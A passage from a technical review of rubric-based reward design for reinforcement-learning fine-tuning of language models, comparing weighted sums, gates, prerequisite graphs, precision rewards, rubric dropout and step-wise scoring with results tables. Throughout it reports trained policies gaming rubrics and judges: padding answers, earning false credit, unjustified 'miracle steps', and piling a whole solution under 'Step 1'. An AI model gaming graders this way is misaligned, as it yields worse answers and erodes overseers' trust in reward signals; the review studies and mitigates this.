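A single failure makes the product zero and forfeits the whole dimension. If the answer complies with each criterion independently with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the gain in expected reward per unit of *p<sub>i</sub>* is

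$$G_i=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in D_k,\;j\ne i}p_j$$

This gain is constant in a weighted sum, but here it depends on how likely the answer is to meet the dimension's other criteria. Suppose the test question's key step (5 points) shares a dimension with the definition of sensitivity (2 points), and 5% of answers contain the key step while 90% contain the definition. On a 100-point scale, raising the share of answers with the key step by one percentage point adds 0.53 points, compared with 0.42 under the weighted sum. The same increase for the definition adds only 0.03, compared with 0.17.

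However, this grouping gives the terse correct answer a score of 0, because it doesn't define sensitivity, while the polished wrong answer earns 5/12 from the other dimension. Putting the key step in its own dimension and the minor items in another restores the original scores of 5/12 for the correct answer and 7/12 for the wrong one. But an answer with only three of the four minor items would now get nothing for them. Neither grouping ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, because the reward still adds up the dimensions.

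Each dimension also has a failure clause, which voids the dimension if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. Extra points can offset a negative weight, but nothing else in the answer can offset a failure. The judge reads a paragraph describing the dimension and its failure clause, and returns one verdict.

### How much the medical runs recovered

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter medical policies, averaged over three runs for each trained arm. Appropriateness is again the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, and coverage is the score on the prompt-specific criteria.

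| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| **Protocol-level rubrics** | **36.8** | **35.0** | **9,800** |
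| Without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Partial credit per dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| A single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and the full method recovered 10.8 of them. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers 42% shorter scored only about a point higher.

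Requiring every criterion to be met doesn't seem to be necessary either. Scoring each dimension from 0 to 3 worked about as well, and so did a single holistic score (the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues). None of these rewards gives points for a criterion by itself. Removing the failure clauses lowered performance by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

Protocol-level rubrics slow the decline in appropriateness but don't stop it. In repeat runs, appropriateness fell from 50.3 after 50 steps to 35.3 by step 300 with protocol-level rubrics, and from 35.9 to 23.8 with the sum. Judges also compared answers from the protocol-trained policy and the untrained model without using a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 33% of decided medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

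Protocol-level rubrics worked better when combined with other changes. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model (coefficient 0.01), the policy trained on them scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters. The policy trained on the weighted sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7. Without the penalty, adding the criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised the protocol-trained policy's appropriateness to 43.1.

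A model fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, to imitate RubricHub's published answers, scored even higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, and came close to the protocol-trained policy on HealthBench. Each of those answers was the best of six by rubric score, so the criteria can help select good answers from a small fixed set, even though optimizing their sum does damage. However, the imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 12 points.

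In science, changing only the combining rule helped much less. Of the 11.2 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, word-for-word grouping and holistic scoring each recovered at most 3.2, while the full method recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require an actual derivation, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that a long string of such requirements overburdens the judge. Rewriting the criteria one at a time didn't help much either, so the gain seems to come from turning a group of criteria into a coherent description.

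Requiring more criteria to be met at once also makes the training signal sparser. With a single dimension, the rewards within about two thirds of the groups were identical, so those groups produced no update. Appropriateness didn't fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several dimensions.

### Gates on essential criteria

A gate makes the whole reward depend on the most important criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one at Huawei to train a model that answers questions about images. Their method, RLR<sup>3</sup>, labels each criterion essential or additional and multiplies the weighted sum by a factor *m*:

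$$\tilde r=m\sum_k w_k s_k$$

The factor is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is 1. A second factor cancels the reward when a response contains repetition loops or mixes languages.

With a perfect judge, a gate on the key step ranks the two answers to the test question correctly at any positive weight, because the polished wrong answer scores 0. With the imperfect judge from the earlier example, which credits the key step in 90% of answers that contain it and 40% of answers that don't, the average rewards at a key weight of 8 are:

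| Rule | Terse answer, "about 9%" | Polished answer, "90%" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.9 × 8/15 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 15/15 = 0.40 |

With the gate, the correct answer scores higher on average at any key weight above 5.6, compared with 14 for the sum. But in a single grading, the correct answer still scores higher only 54% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. It scores lower 40% of the time, and both answers score 0 in the other 6%.

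The gate also increases the reward for fooling the judge. False credit for the key step raises the polished answer to 15/15 from 0 under the gate, compared with from 7/15 under the sum. Such errors may persist during training. In Fan and Yoon's runs, stronger judges detected credit given for entirely missing content throughout training.

Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by checking criteria with a program wherever possible. A language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. A judge model trained to check criteria handles the rest. Together, the two methods were right on 95.0% of criteria for ordinary answers. They still gave undeserved credit in 11.5% of cases when the answer never reached a conclusion, and in 18.0% when it was designed to fool the judge. Without the program, those rates were 15.1% and 21.2%.

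A gate can also give every answer in a GRPO group a score of 0, and the group then produces no update. With a perfect judge, this would happen in 85% of groups in the earlier example, where 2% of answers contain the key step. No update may be better than one based on headings and caveats, but the policy would learn nothing from most of its answers.

RLR<sup>3</sup> partly avoids this problem for criteria with graded scores, such as how closely a transcription matches the text in an image. It stretches the scores within each group before applying the gate, so if every answer falls short but some come closer than others, the best one gets 0.5 on that criterion and can pass. Stretching doesn't help with a yes-or-no criterion that every answer fails.

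On three training sets, RLR<sup>3</sup> raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training that checked only the final answer. RLR<sup>3</sup> adds the extra criteria, the new checks and the gate together, so this comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

### Prerequisite graphs

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared gates with a plain sum and found that the gates did worse. False credit propagation happens when a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent. An answer might earn points for using evidence well when its evidence is wrong, or lose points for omitting a caveat about medical advice it never gave.

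Their method, GEAR, represents these conditions as a graph. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric, but no answers, and links each criterion to those it depends on. Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of the dependent criterion's score that remains when the condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the condition determines whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge gives criterion *i* a score *p<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

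$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \text{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria that *i* depends on. The reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose the rubric for the test question also has a criterion for explaining why most positive results are false alarms, and the key step is a strong prerequisite for it. Suppose also that the judge scores the explanation 0.9. If the key step scores 0.9, the explanation counts as 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.83. If the key step scores 0.1, it counts as 0.25.

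Lv and colleagues trained two models with three runs per rule. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's rubric scores on held-out medical, writing and legal prompts.

| Combining rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Same graph, hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| **GEAR** | **62.9** | **79.6** | **75.2** |

Hard gates also did worse than the sum on all three benchmarks for the second model, Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy verdicts, since one mistaken rejection removes valid credit for every criterion that depends on it. The test is harsher than a gate on a single key step because the hard version turns every link between criteria into a gate, and an average HealthBench rubric has 10.9 links among 11.5 criteria.

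Rearranging the links at random lowered the HealthBench score to 55.8, slightly below the score from simply summing the criteria, so it matters which criteria are linked. Some of the benefit can be had without a graph. Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and then summing as usual raised the average over both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

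These scores measure rubric coverage on the same kind of criteria used in training, so they can't show whether the answers became padded. People preferred the GEAR-trained answers in 72.9% of decided comparisons, but they judged fit to the rubric rather than medical correctness.

A graph also helps only where a real dependency exists. In the test question, advice to see a doctor is reasonable whether or not the answer uses the prevalence, so an accurate graph wouldn't reduce the points for that advice. If the graph did make all four minor items depend on the key step, and the judge were perfect, even weak links would lower the polished answer's score from 7/12 to 4.2/12, or 0.35, below the terse answer's 0.42. Two people checked 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but they didn't check for links the model had missed.

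### Counting unnecessary and false content

None of these rules directly measures how much of an answer is padding. Ryu and colleagues point out that rubric coverage measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer's content that is both necessary and correct.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, discarding headings and greetings. The judge then decides which units contribute to which criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which it divides equally among its matching units, so four sentences that all advise seeing a doctor get a quarter each. A unit's necessity credit is the total it receives from all criteria. The judge chooses a threshold for the answer, and *N<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if unit *i* reaches it. Separately, *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if everything the unit claims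 is correct. For an answer with *n* units,

$$\text{Prec}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i,\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

Here Rec is the ordinary rubric coverage, and values of β above 1 give it more weight. The F-score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a very low value of either part sharply lowers the reward.

If the terse answer to the test question is a single necessary and correct sentence, its precision is 1 and its coverage is 5/12, so its *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.59. If the polished answer has eight sentences and only three are necessary and correct, its precision is 3/8 and its coverage is 7/12, so its *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.46. But cutting the polished answer to those three sentences and the false claim of 90% raises its precision to 3/4 and its *F*<sub>1</sub> to 0.66. The wrong answer then scores higher than the terse one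 again, because its most important mistake counts as only one false sentence out of four.

In training, the precision term had a large effect. The table compares FORK (β = 1) with three other rewards. All runs used the same policy and medical prompts as the reweighting experiment. Under "direct precision", the judge labels each sentence necessary or not without calculating credits. Under "overall preference", the reward depends only on whether the judge prefers the new answer to the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results, and the win rates are against the untrained model.

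| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Direct precision | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| **FORK** | **32.5** | **53.2** | **3,533** | **68.0%** | **74.1%** |

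The FORK policy kept most of the gain in coverage and beat the untrained model in most comparisons. Under a second set of judging instructions, its win rates were higher, at 84.8% and 88.6%. Training on overall preference produced similar win rates but about five points less coverage. Ryu and colleagues didn't use the physicians' consensus criteria, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for protocol-level rubrics.

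The harmonic mean limits how much high precision can make up for low coverage, and vice versa. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, precision rose to 55.3% but coverage fell to 26.2%, because the policy could offset missing content with the precision it gained by writing less. Within coverage, however, the criteria are still added together as before.

FORK depends heavily on the judge and the rubric. When the training judge labeled necessity directly, its verdicts correlated at only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The credit system was more reliable. Ryu and colleagues took 40 answers and deleted the sentences it had marked as unnecessary, and coverage barely fell until about 40% of the text was gone. But "unnecessary" means only that no criterion requires the content. If an answer includes a warning that the rubric's writer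 forgot, FORK lowers its score, whereas under the weighted sum the warning doesn't change the score.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, keeps the weighted sum but removes a random part of the rubric at every training step. All answers in a group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organized" on every prompt earns points only on steps that keep that criterion.

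The table shows the scores that a stronger judge gave Qwen3-8B on held-out questions, at the best checkpoint and on average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench, best | HealthBench, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the late decline. In both domains, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given a higher score than the late average of either dropout run. Finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't afford that grading.

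The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Two 4-billion-parameter runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, and the ordinary run scored 23.2. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped.

A variant called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria require the same thing and each is independently removed with a 50% chance, all three are removed in only one step in eight, compared with half of the steps when they are removed as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons, although the largest gain is relative to the weaker of the two runs above.

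Random dropping is as likely to remove the key step as any other criterion. Suppose the key step has a weight of 8 in the test question, and the method drops two of the five criteria at each training step. The key step is kept 60% of the time, and the correct answer then scores higher. The other 40% of the time, the polished wrong answer scores higher. If a group contains equal numbers of the two answers, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the margin, so the average push towards the correct answer is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 1 under the full rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting some criteria from dropout but haven't tested it.

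They also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench late in training, compared with 28.2 for the ordinary run, possibly because the verdicts vary most on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Their version left out POW3R's gradual updating and its balancing of categories, so the original method may perform differently.

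### When breadth is the goal

Rules that discourage isolated points can also discourage useful breadth. The ResearchQA benchmark consists of scholarly questions for which a good answer covers many aspects of a field. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 on it after training on the weighted sum and 61.1 after training on protocol-level rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 and 64.9, respectively. These gaps are small, but they favor the weighted sum, whereas the protocol-trained models scored higher on most of the other benchmarks.

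FORK lost more coverage on ResearchQA, scoring 58.9% with β = 1.25, compared with 64.4% for the coverage reward. Yet a judge without the rubric preferred the FORK policy to the untrained model in 67.1% of comparisons, and preferred the coverage-trained policy to that model in only 16.1%. The narrower answer may be better for a reader who wants a usable explanation, but a literature review is worse for each line of research it omits. A gate is also of little use if no single point decides whether the answer is right.

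## Grading the reasoning steps themselves

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, even in mathematics, where one point usually decides whether an answer is right and a program can check it. In the test question, the false-positive rate is 9%, and the chance of disease after a positive result also happens to be about 9%. An answer of "the test is wrong 9% of the time, so the risk is 9%" gets the right number without using the prevalence, and a grader that checks only the number gives it full reward.

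### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for solutions of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then reviewed its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and found six types of flaw in those that reached correct answers.

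| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Loses the thread, then writes down the correct value with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
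| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The 9% answer is a numerical coincidence, and so is one of the paper's own cases. In that problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three moves, and the solver has to find where it started. The model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right because two rounds return any point to its starting position.

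Some of these flaws are easy to repair. A solution that fails to rule out *x* = 0 needs one more line, but a solution with a miracle step has no derivation to repair. To find out where the correct answers came from, Yuan and colleagues had the model give a final answer without any reasoning and collected its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. (On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time.) The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other flaws. They suspect that the model memorized many of the answers during its original training, though they call the link a correlation. If so, rewarding only the answer reinforces recall as much as it would a real derivation.

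Larger models have the problem too. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers had all been unsound, GPT-5 gave unsound solutions 14% of the time and o4-mini 48% of the time. Both models are from 2025.

### A rubric for the derivation

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each training problem and grade sample solutions against it. A second small model learned to predict those grades, and its score from 0 to 10 replaced the answer-only reward.

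The prompt for writing the rubrics gives most of the weight to the derivation. In its example, a geometry proof, 1 point goes to stating a strategy, 6 to the calculations that establish the required properties, and 3 to linking those properties to the conclusion. Each criterion must name something a grader can observe, such as citing a theorem. The prompt forbids vague terms like "rigor" and criteria that only one method can satisfy.

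The table compares the two trained policies. Gemini judged which solutions were sound.

| Measure | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct answer in 1,024 tries | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a correct and sound solution in 1,024 tries | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
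| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

The improvement is large, although the standard is generous, requiring only one sound solution in 1,024 tries. Irrelevant errors may have increased because the solutions were longer, which left more room for small slips. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy was not simply earning reward for length, because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). That is weak evidence, since harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors.

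Gemini's verdicts agreed well with the annotators' (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), and a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. But Gemini also supplied the rubrics and the training grades, and the answer-only policy used neither. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the rubric from that of a stronger teacher.

### Credit for each step

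This reward is still one number for the whole solution, so GRPO gives sound and unsound steps equal credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that credit is misplaced. A judge checked every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. That 49.9% probably overstates how much sound reasoning those solutions contained, because the judge assumed all earlier steps were correct and so counted a valid calculation from a false premise as a correct step.

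The method needs a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, compares its correct and flawed solutions, and writes seven or eight rubric items. Each item describes a recommended step, a pitfall, or an optional insight that earns a bonus. The recommended steps share 0.8 points, the bonuses share 1 point, and the pitfalls share −1, so a longer list doesn't increase the total.

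The policy has to write its solution under numbered step headings. For each item, the judge returns whether the solution meets it and the number of the step it concerns. Let *d<sub>k,i</sub>* be the points that step *k* of solution *i* collects, and let *r<sub>i</sub>* be a reward for the whole solution, 90% for the correct answer and 10% for the format. Every token in step *k* then gets the advantage

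$$\hat A_{k,i}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

Suppose a group contains two right and two wrong answers to the test question, and all four define sensitivity in step 1 and give the risk in step 2. The rubric lists the definition and the correct calculation as recommended, worth 0.4 points each, and "gives the sensitivity as the answer" as a pitfall. Step 1 earns 0.4 in every answer, so its second term is zero. Step 2 earns 0.4 in the right answers and −1 in the wrong ones, so its second term is +1 and −1 respectively. Adding the first term gives the wrong answers −1 for the definition and −2 for the false conclusion. Training therefore still discourages the correct definition in the wrong answers, but half as strongly as the mistake.

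The method matches steps by number, so it can compare a definition in one solution with a calculation in another. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, instead assigns each criterion's credit to the opening portion of the answer that supports the judge's verdict.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. The answer-only row uses DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. The row below it uses Xie and colleagues' version of the method in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), which has separate criteria for facts and for the reasoning process but combines them into one score.

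| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Factual and process criteria, one score | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| Rubric, one score per answer | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| **Rubric, scored by step** | **72.5** | **75.8** |

The last two rows used the same rubrics, judge and training data, so the gain of about 3 points comes from assigning credit to individual steps. The gain was larger on problems that need long solutions. In the hardest fifth of one olympiad benchmark, step scoring added 13.4 points, compared with 0.7 in the easiest fifth. The kind of criterion mattered less. Step scoring still beat the single score by 2.9 to 4.3 points when the rubrics contained only recommended steps, only pitfalls or only bonuses. On four programming benchmarks, step scoring's advantage was 0.2 to 1.5 points.

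The evidence that the reasoning itself became sounder is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong step, compared with 10 of 29 under the single score. Only two of the single-score policy's correct answers contained a wrong step, so half of the difference comes from getting more answers right.

Step scoring also reduced aimless self-correction. Solutions contained an average of 14.8 phrases like "wait, no", compared with 25.4 under the single score. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.9, so both rubric rewards increased second-guessing.

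The comparison between solutions was essential. When Xie and colleagues used each step's points without comparing them across the group, average accuracy fell to 56.8%, because the policy had learned to write its whole solution under "Step 1" and collect all the points there. They also argue that keeping the rubric out of the first term stops a policy from inflating its reward by gaming the rubric. But a step that the judge wrongly scores highly still gets extra credit for its own tokens, and merging the two terms lowered accuracy by only half a point.

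### Steps that a program can check

In formal logic, a program can check the steps as well as the answer. *Rubric as Reward* (not the similarly titled paper by Gunjal and colleagues) scores solutions to logic problems on five separately weighted criteria. Programs check the final answer, the format and the validity of each step. The validity check uses Z3, a solver that decides whether a statement follows from others. The other two criteria, which require judgment, are whether the solution uses the given premises and whether its reasoning is complete.

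The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 hard questions, in which the model has to say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Scoring the machine-checked criteria separately gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, which was 6.6 points (11 questions) above the baseline. This reward also gave the most balanced accuracy across the three verdicts, and it beat a composite built from the same checks. A weighted sum of separate scores is also a single number, so the advantage presumably comes from how the two rewards graded or weighted the checks.

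Some conditions had almost the same accuracy but quite different scores on the individual criteria. Training raised scores on the criteria a program could check and lowered scores on those that require judgment, which *Rubric as Reward* calls an optimization tax. A high weight on valid steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the solution contains the right steps. For example, "The sensitivity is 90%, so 9 of the 10 people with the disease test positive" is valid, but it doesn't answer the test question.

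*Logic-Verified GRPO* gave each step credit in proportion to its formal validity, using the same model and the same two collections of logic problems. Both GRPO variants it tested raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, so grading the steps made little difference to how often the model was right, but it made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

### Giving a key step its weight

Outside formal logic, someone has to write the criterion for a key step, and its wording affects whether the weight has the intended effect. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, generate weighted criteria from the prompt alone, before the policy has written any answers. They want criteria that each test one thing, overlap little, can be judged separately, and still distinguish between answers that are all broadly acceptable. By that standard,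 "uses headings" is a poor criterion for the test question, because nearly every answer soon meets it. Using three overlapping criteria for the prevalence to raise the key step's total is also a poor choice, because the step's importance should show in its weight.

Splitting a key step too finely can also reward wrong answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), which describes how experts at the data company Surge AI write training rubrics, recommends testing the smallest *meaningful* unit. If the rubric for the test question had separate items for mentioning the prevalence, doing a calculation and stating a percentage, the polished 90% answer could earn most of the points. A better criterion is "divides the true positives by all positives, as counts or as probabilities, and gets about 9%". The answer that copies the false-positive rate would also fail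 this criterion.

The drawback is that this criterion has several parts, and the audit by Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit for such criteria when an answer meets only some of the parts. Mehta and colleagues guard against this with a flip test. The criterion's author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. Here the author would replace the calculation with "the false-positive rate is 9%, so the risk is 9%". If the judge still gives credit, the criterion needs rewording. Mehta and colleagues also put the correct value into the criterion, so that the judge only has to compare the answer against it.

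A criterion can reward the number of steps by accident. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) shows how to catch this, using a multiple-choice question whose answer is the only number not divisible by 3. A proposed criterion required at least two separate reasoning steps. It looked useful at first because editing an answer to violate it removed the whole justification, and a model preferred the original. The second comparison started from an answer with a one-step justification. Splitting that step in two to satisfy the criterion didn't improve the answer, so the method rejected the criterion. Instructions to the judge can also help. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells the judge that more reasoning isn't automatically better and that a concise answer shouldn't lose points for brevity. A materially wrong central claim normally keeps the score on a correctness criterion below 40,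 however detailed the answer is.

The reward formula can limit what minor items are worth together. Mehta and colleagues divide the criteria into required, bonus and penalty sets and average each set separately. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion *c* and 0 otherwise,

$$r=\frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{req}}}s_c+\frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{bonus}}}s_c-\frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c\in C_{\text{pen}}}(1-s_c)$$

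Suppose the key step in the test question is the only required criterion and the four minor items are bonuses. The terse correct answer scores 1 and the polished wrong one scores α, so the correct answer scores higher whenever α is below 1, even with thirty more bonus items. With *m* required criteria, each is worth 1/*m*, so α must be below 1/*m* to keep bonuses from making up for a missed requirement.

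Mehta and colleagues didn't test this use of the formula in their instruction-following experiment, where every criterion was required and had the same weight. Training on about 900 expert-written rubrics raised the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met from 57.9% to 73.4%. They ran the experiment once and haven't isolated which of their design rules mattered.

The training algorithm also influences how much a criterion's weight affects training. Weng and colleagues skip GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the reward gap between answers affects their advantages, and multiply each answer's difference from the group average by 6. In a group split equally between the terse correct answer and the polished wrong one, a key weight of 8 gives advantages of ±0.2, and a weight of 16 gives ±1.2. GRPO would give ±1 in both cases. In a diagnostic run, the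 policy trained without the division improved faster.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that separate criteria work better when combined with an overall judgment. On RewardBench 2, a test of ranking answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0%, a single overall score 80.0%, and the two together 84.7%. On the mathematics questions, the figures were 84.8%, 84.4% and 88.1%. Separately judged criteria can miss how the parts of an answer fit together, which is often where an argument fails. They did not compare different ways of setting the weights.

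### Valid routes that the rubric doesn't list

A list of steps can penalize a correct solution that takes another route. In their prompt, Xie and colleagues ask for checkpoints from "the standard solution path". One of their published rubrics, for example, covers the problem of finding *xy* + 1/(*xy*) given *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4. Its recommended steps are to multiply the two equations, expand the product and isolate the result, 10. A student who solves for *x* and *y* and substitutes the values also gets 10, but takes none of these steps. The rubric even includes a bonus for not solving for *x* and *y*.

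Across 100 solutions from training, those with correct answers met 74.2% of the recommended steps, and those with wrong answers met 24.7%. The steps track good reasoning, but correct solutions still missed about a quarter of them. Some of those misses may be judge errors or skipped steps, and some are probably other valid approaches. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 compare several independent solutions before writing each rubric, but they acknowledge that one model's preferred strategies may still dominate. The separate reward for the final answer partly protects unusual solutions, since they still get credit if the answer is correct.

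Yuan and colleagues' rule against method-specific criteria addresses the problem more directly, but they warn that their fixed reward model may undervalue new, valid reasoning as the policy improves. A rubric writer can often avoid the conflict by stating what a solution must establish. A solution that uses Bayes' rule would fail the criterion "Finds 9 true positives among about 98 positive results", but solutions using either method can meet the criterion about dividing true positives by all positives.

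### Errors that judges miss

Unsound steps are harder for judges to detect than missing topics. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of detecting correct answers with flawed reasoning. A general-purpose step-scoring model reached an F1 score of 0.38, a language model given the six types of flaw reached 0.55, and the rubric-based reward model reached 0.69. Problem-specific criteria helped, but 17.6% of the solutions that got a perfect 10 were unsound.

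In Xie and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time on whether a solution met an item and 80.7% of the time on which step the item concerned. Even with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge, average accuracy was 71.0%, still 2 points higher than with the single score. But when the usual judge graded the same solutions repeatedly, its verdicts agreed 98% of the time. Most of its errors are therefore probably consistent, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

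Formal checks are more reliable for what they cover. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards a model for proofs that a program accepts, and for agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the final decision. These checks cover the submitted proof and the stated verdicts, but not every step of the plain-language explanation, which can contain errors even when the proof is sound.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

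All of these graders evaluate the text of a solution, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The 64-candidate test showed that a model can often produce the correct answer with no written reasoning. Rewarding such a model for sound derivations may teach it to derive the answer, or to write a better justification for an answer it already has. Either could explain the 71% drop in miracle steps. *VeriLogic* rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer, but this doesn't distinguish the two possibilities, because a justification written for a known answer will also agree with it.

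A sound derivation is useful either way to a reader who wants to check the result. The difference matters when the model is given a problem whose answer it can't recall. A tester can create one by changing the numbers. If the prevalence in the test question rises from 1% to 10%, the correct answer becomes 53%, but a model that recalls the textbook answer or copies the false-positive rate will still output 9%.

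## How an adjusted grader is validated

A developer who changes a grader's weights, criteria or combining rule needs evidence that the new grader is better than the old one. A higher score under the new weights doesn't show this, because the weights define the scale. For example, raising the key step's weight from 5 to 8 in the test question increases the terse answer's reward from 0.42 to 0.53, even though the answer is the same.

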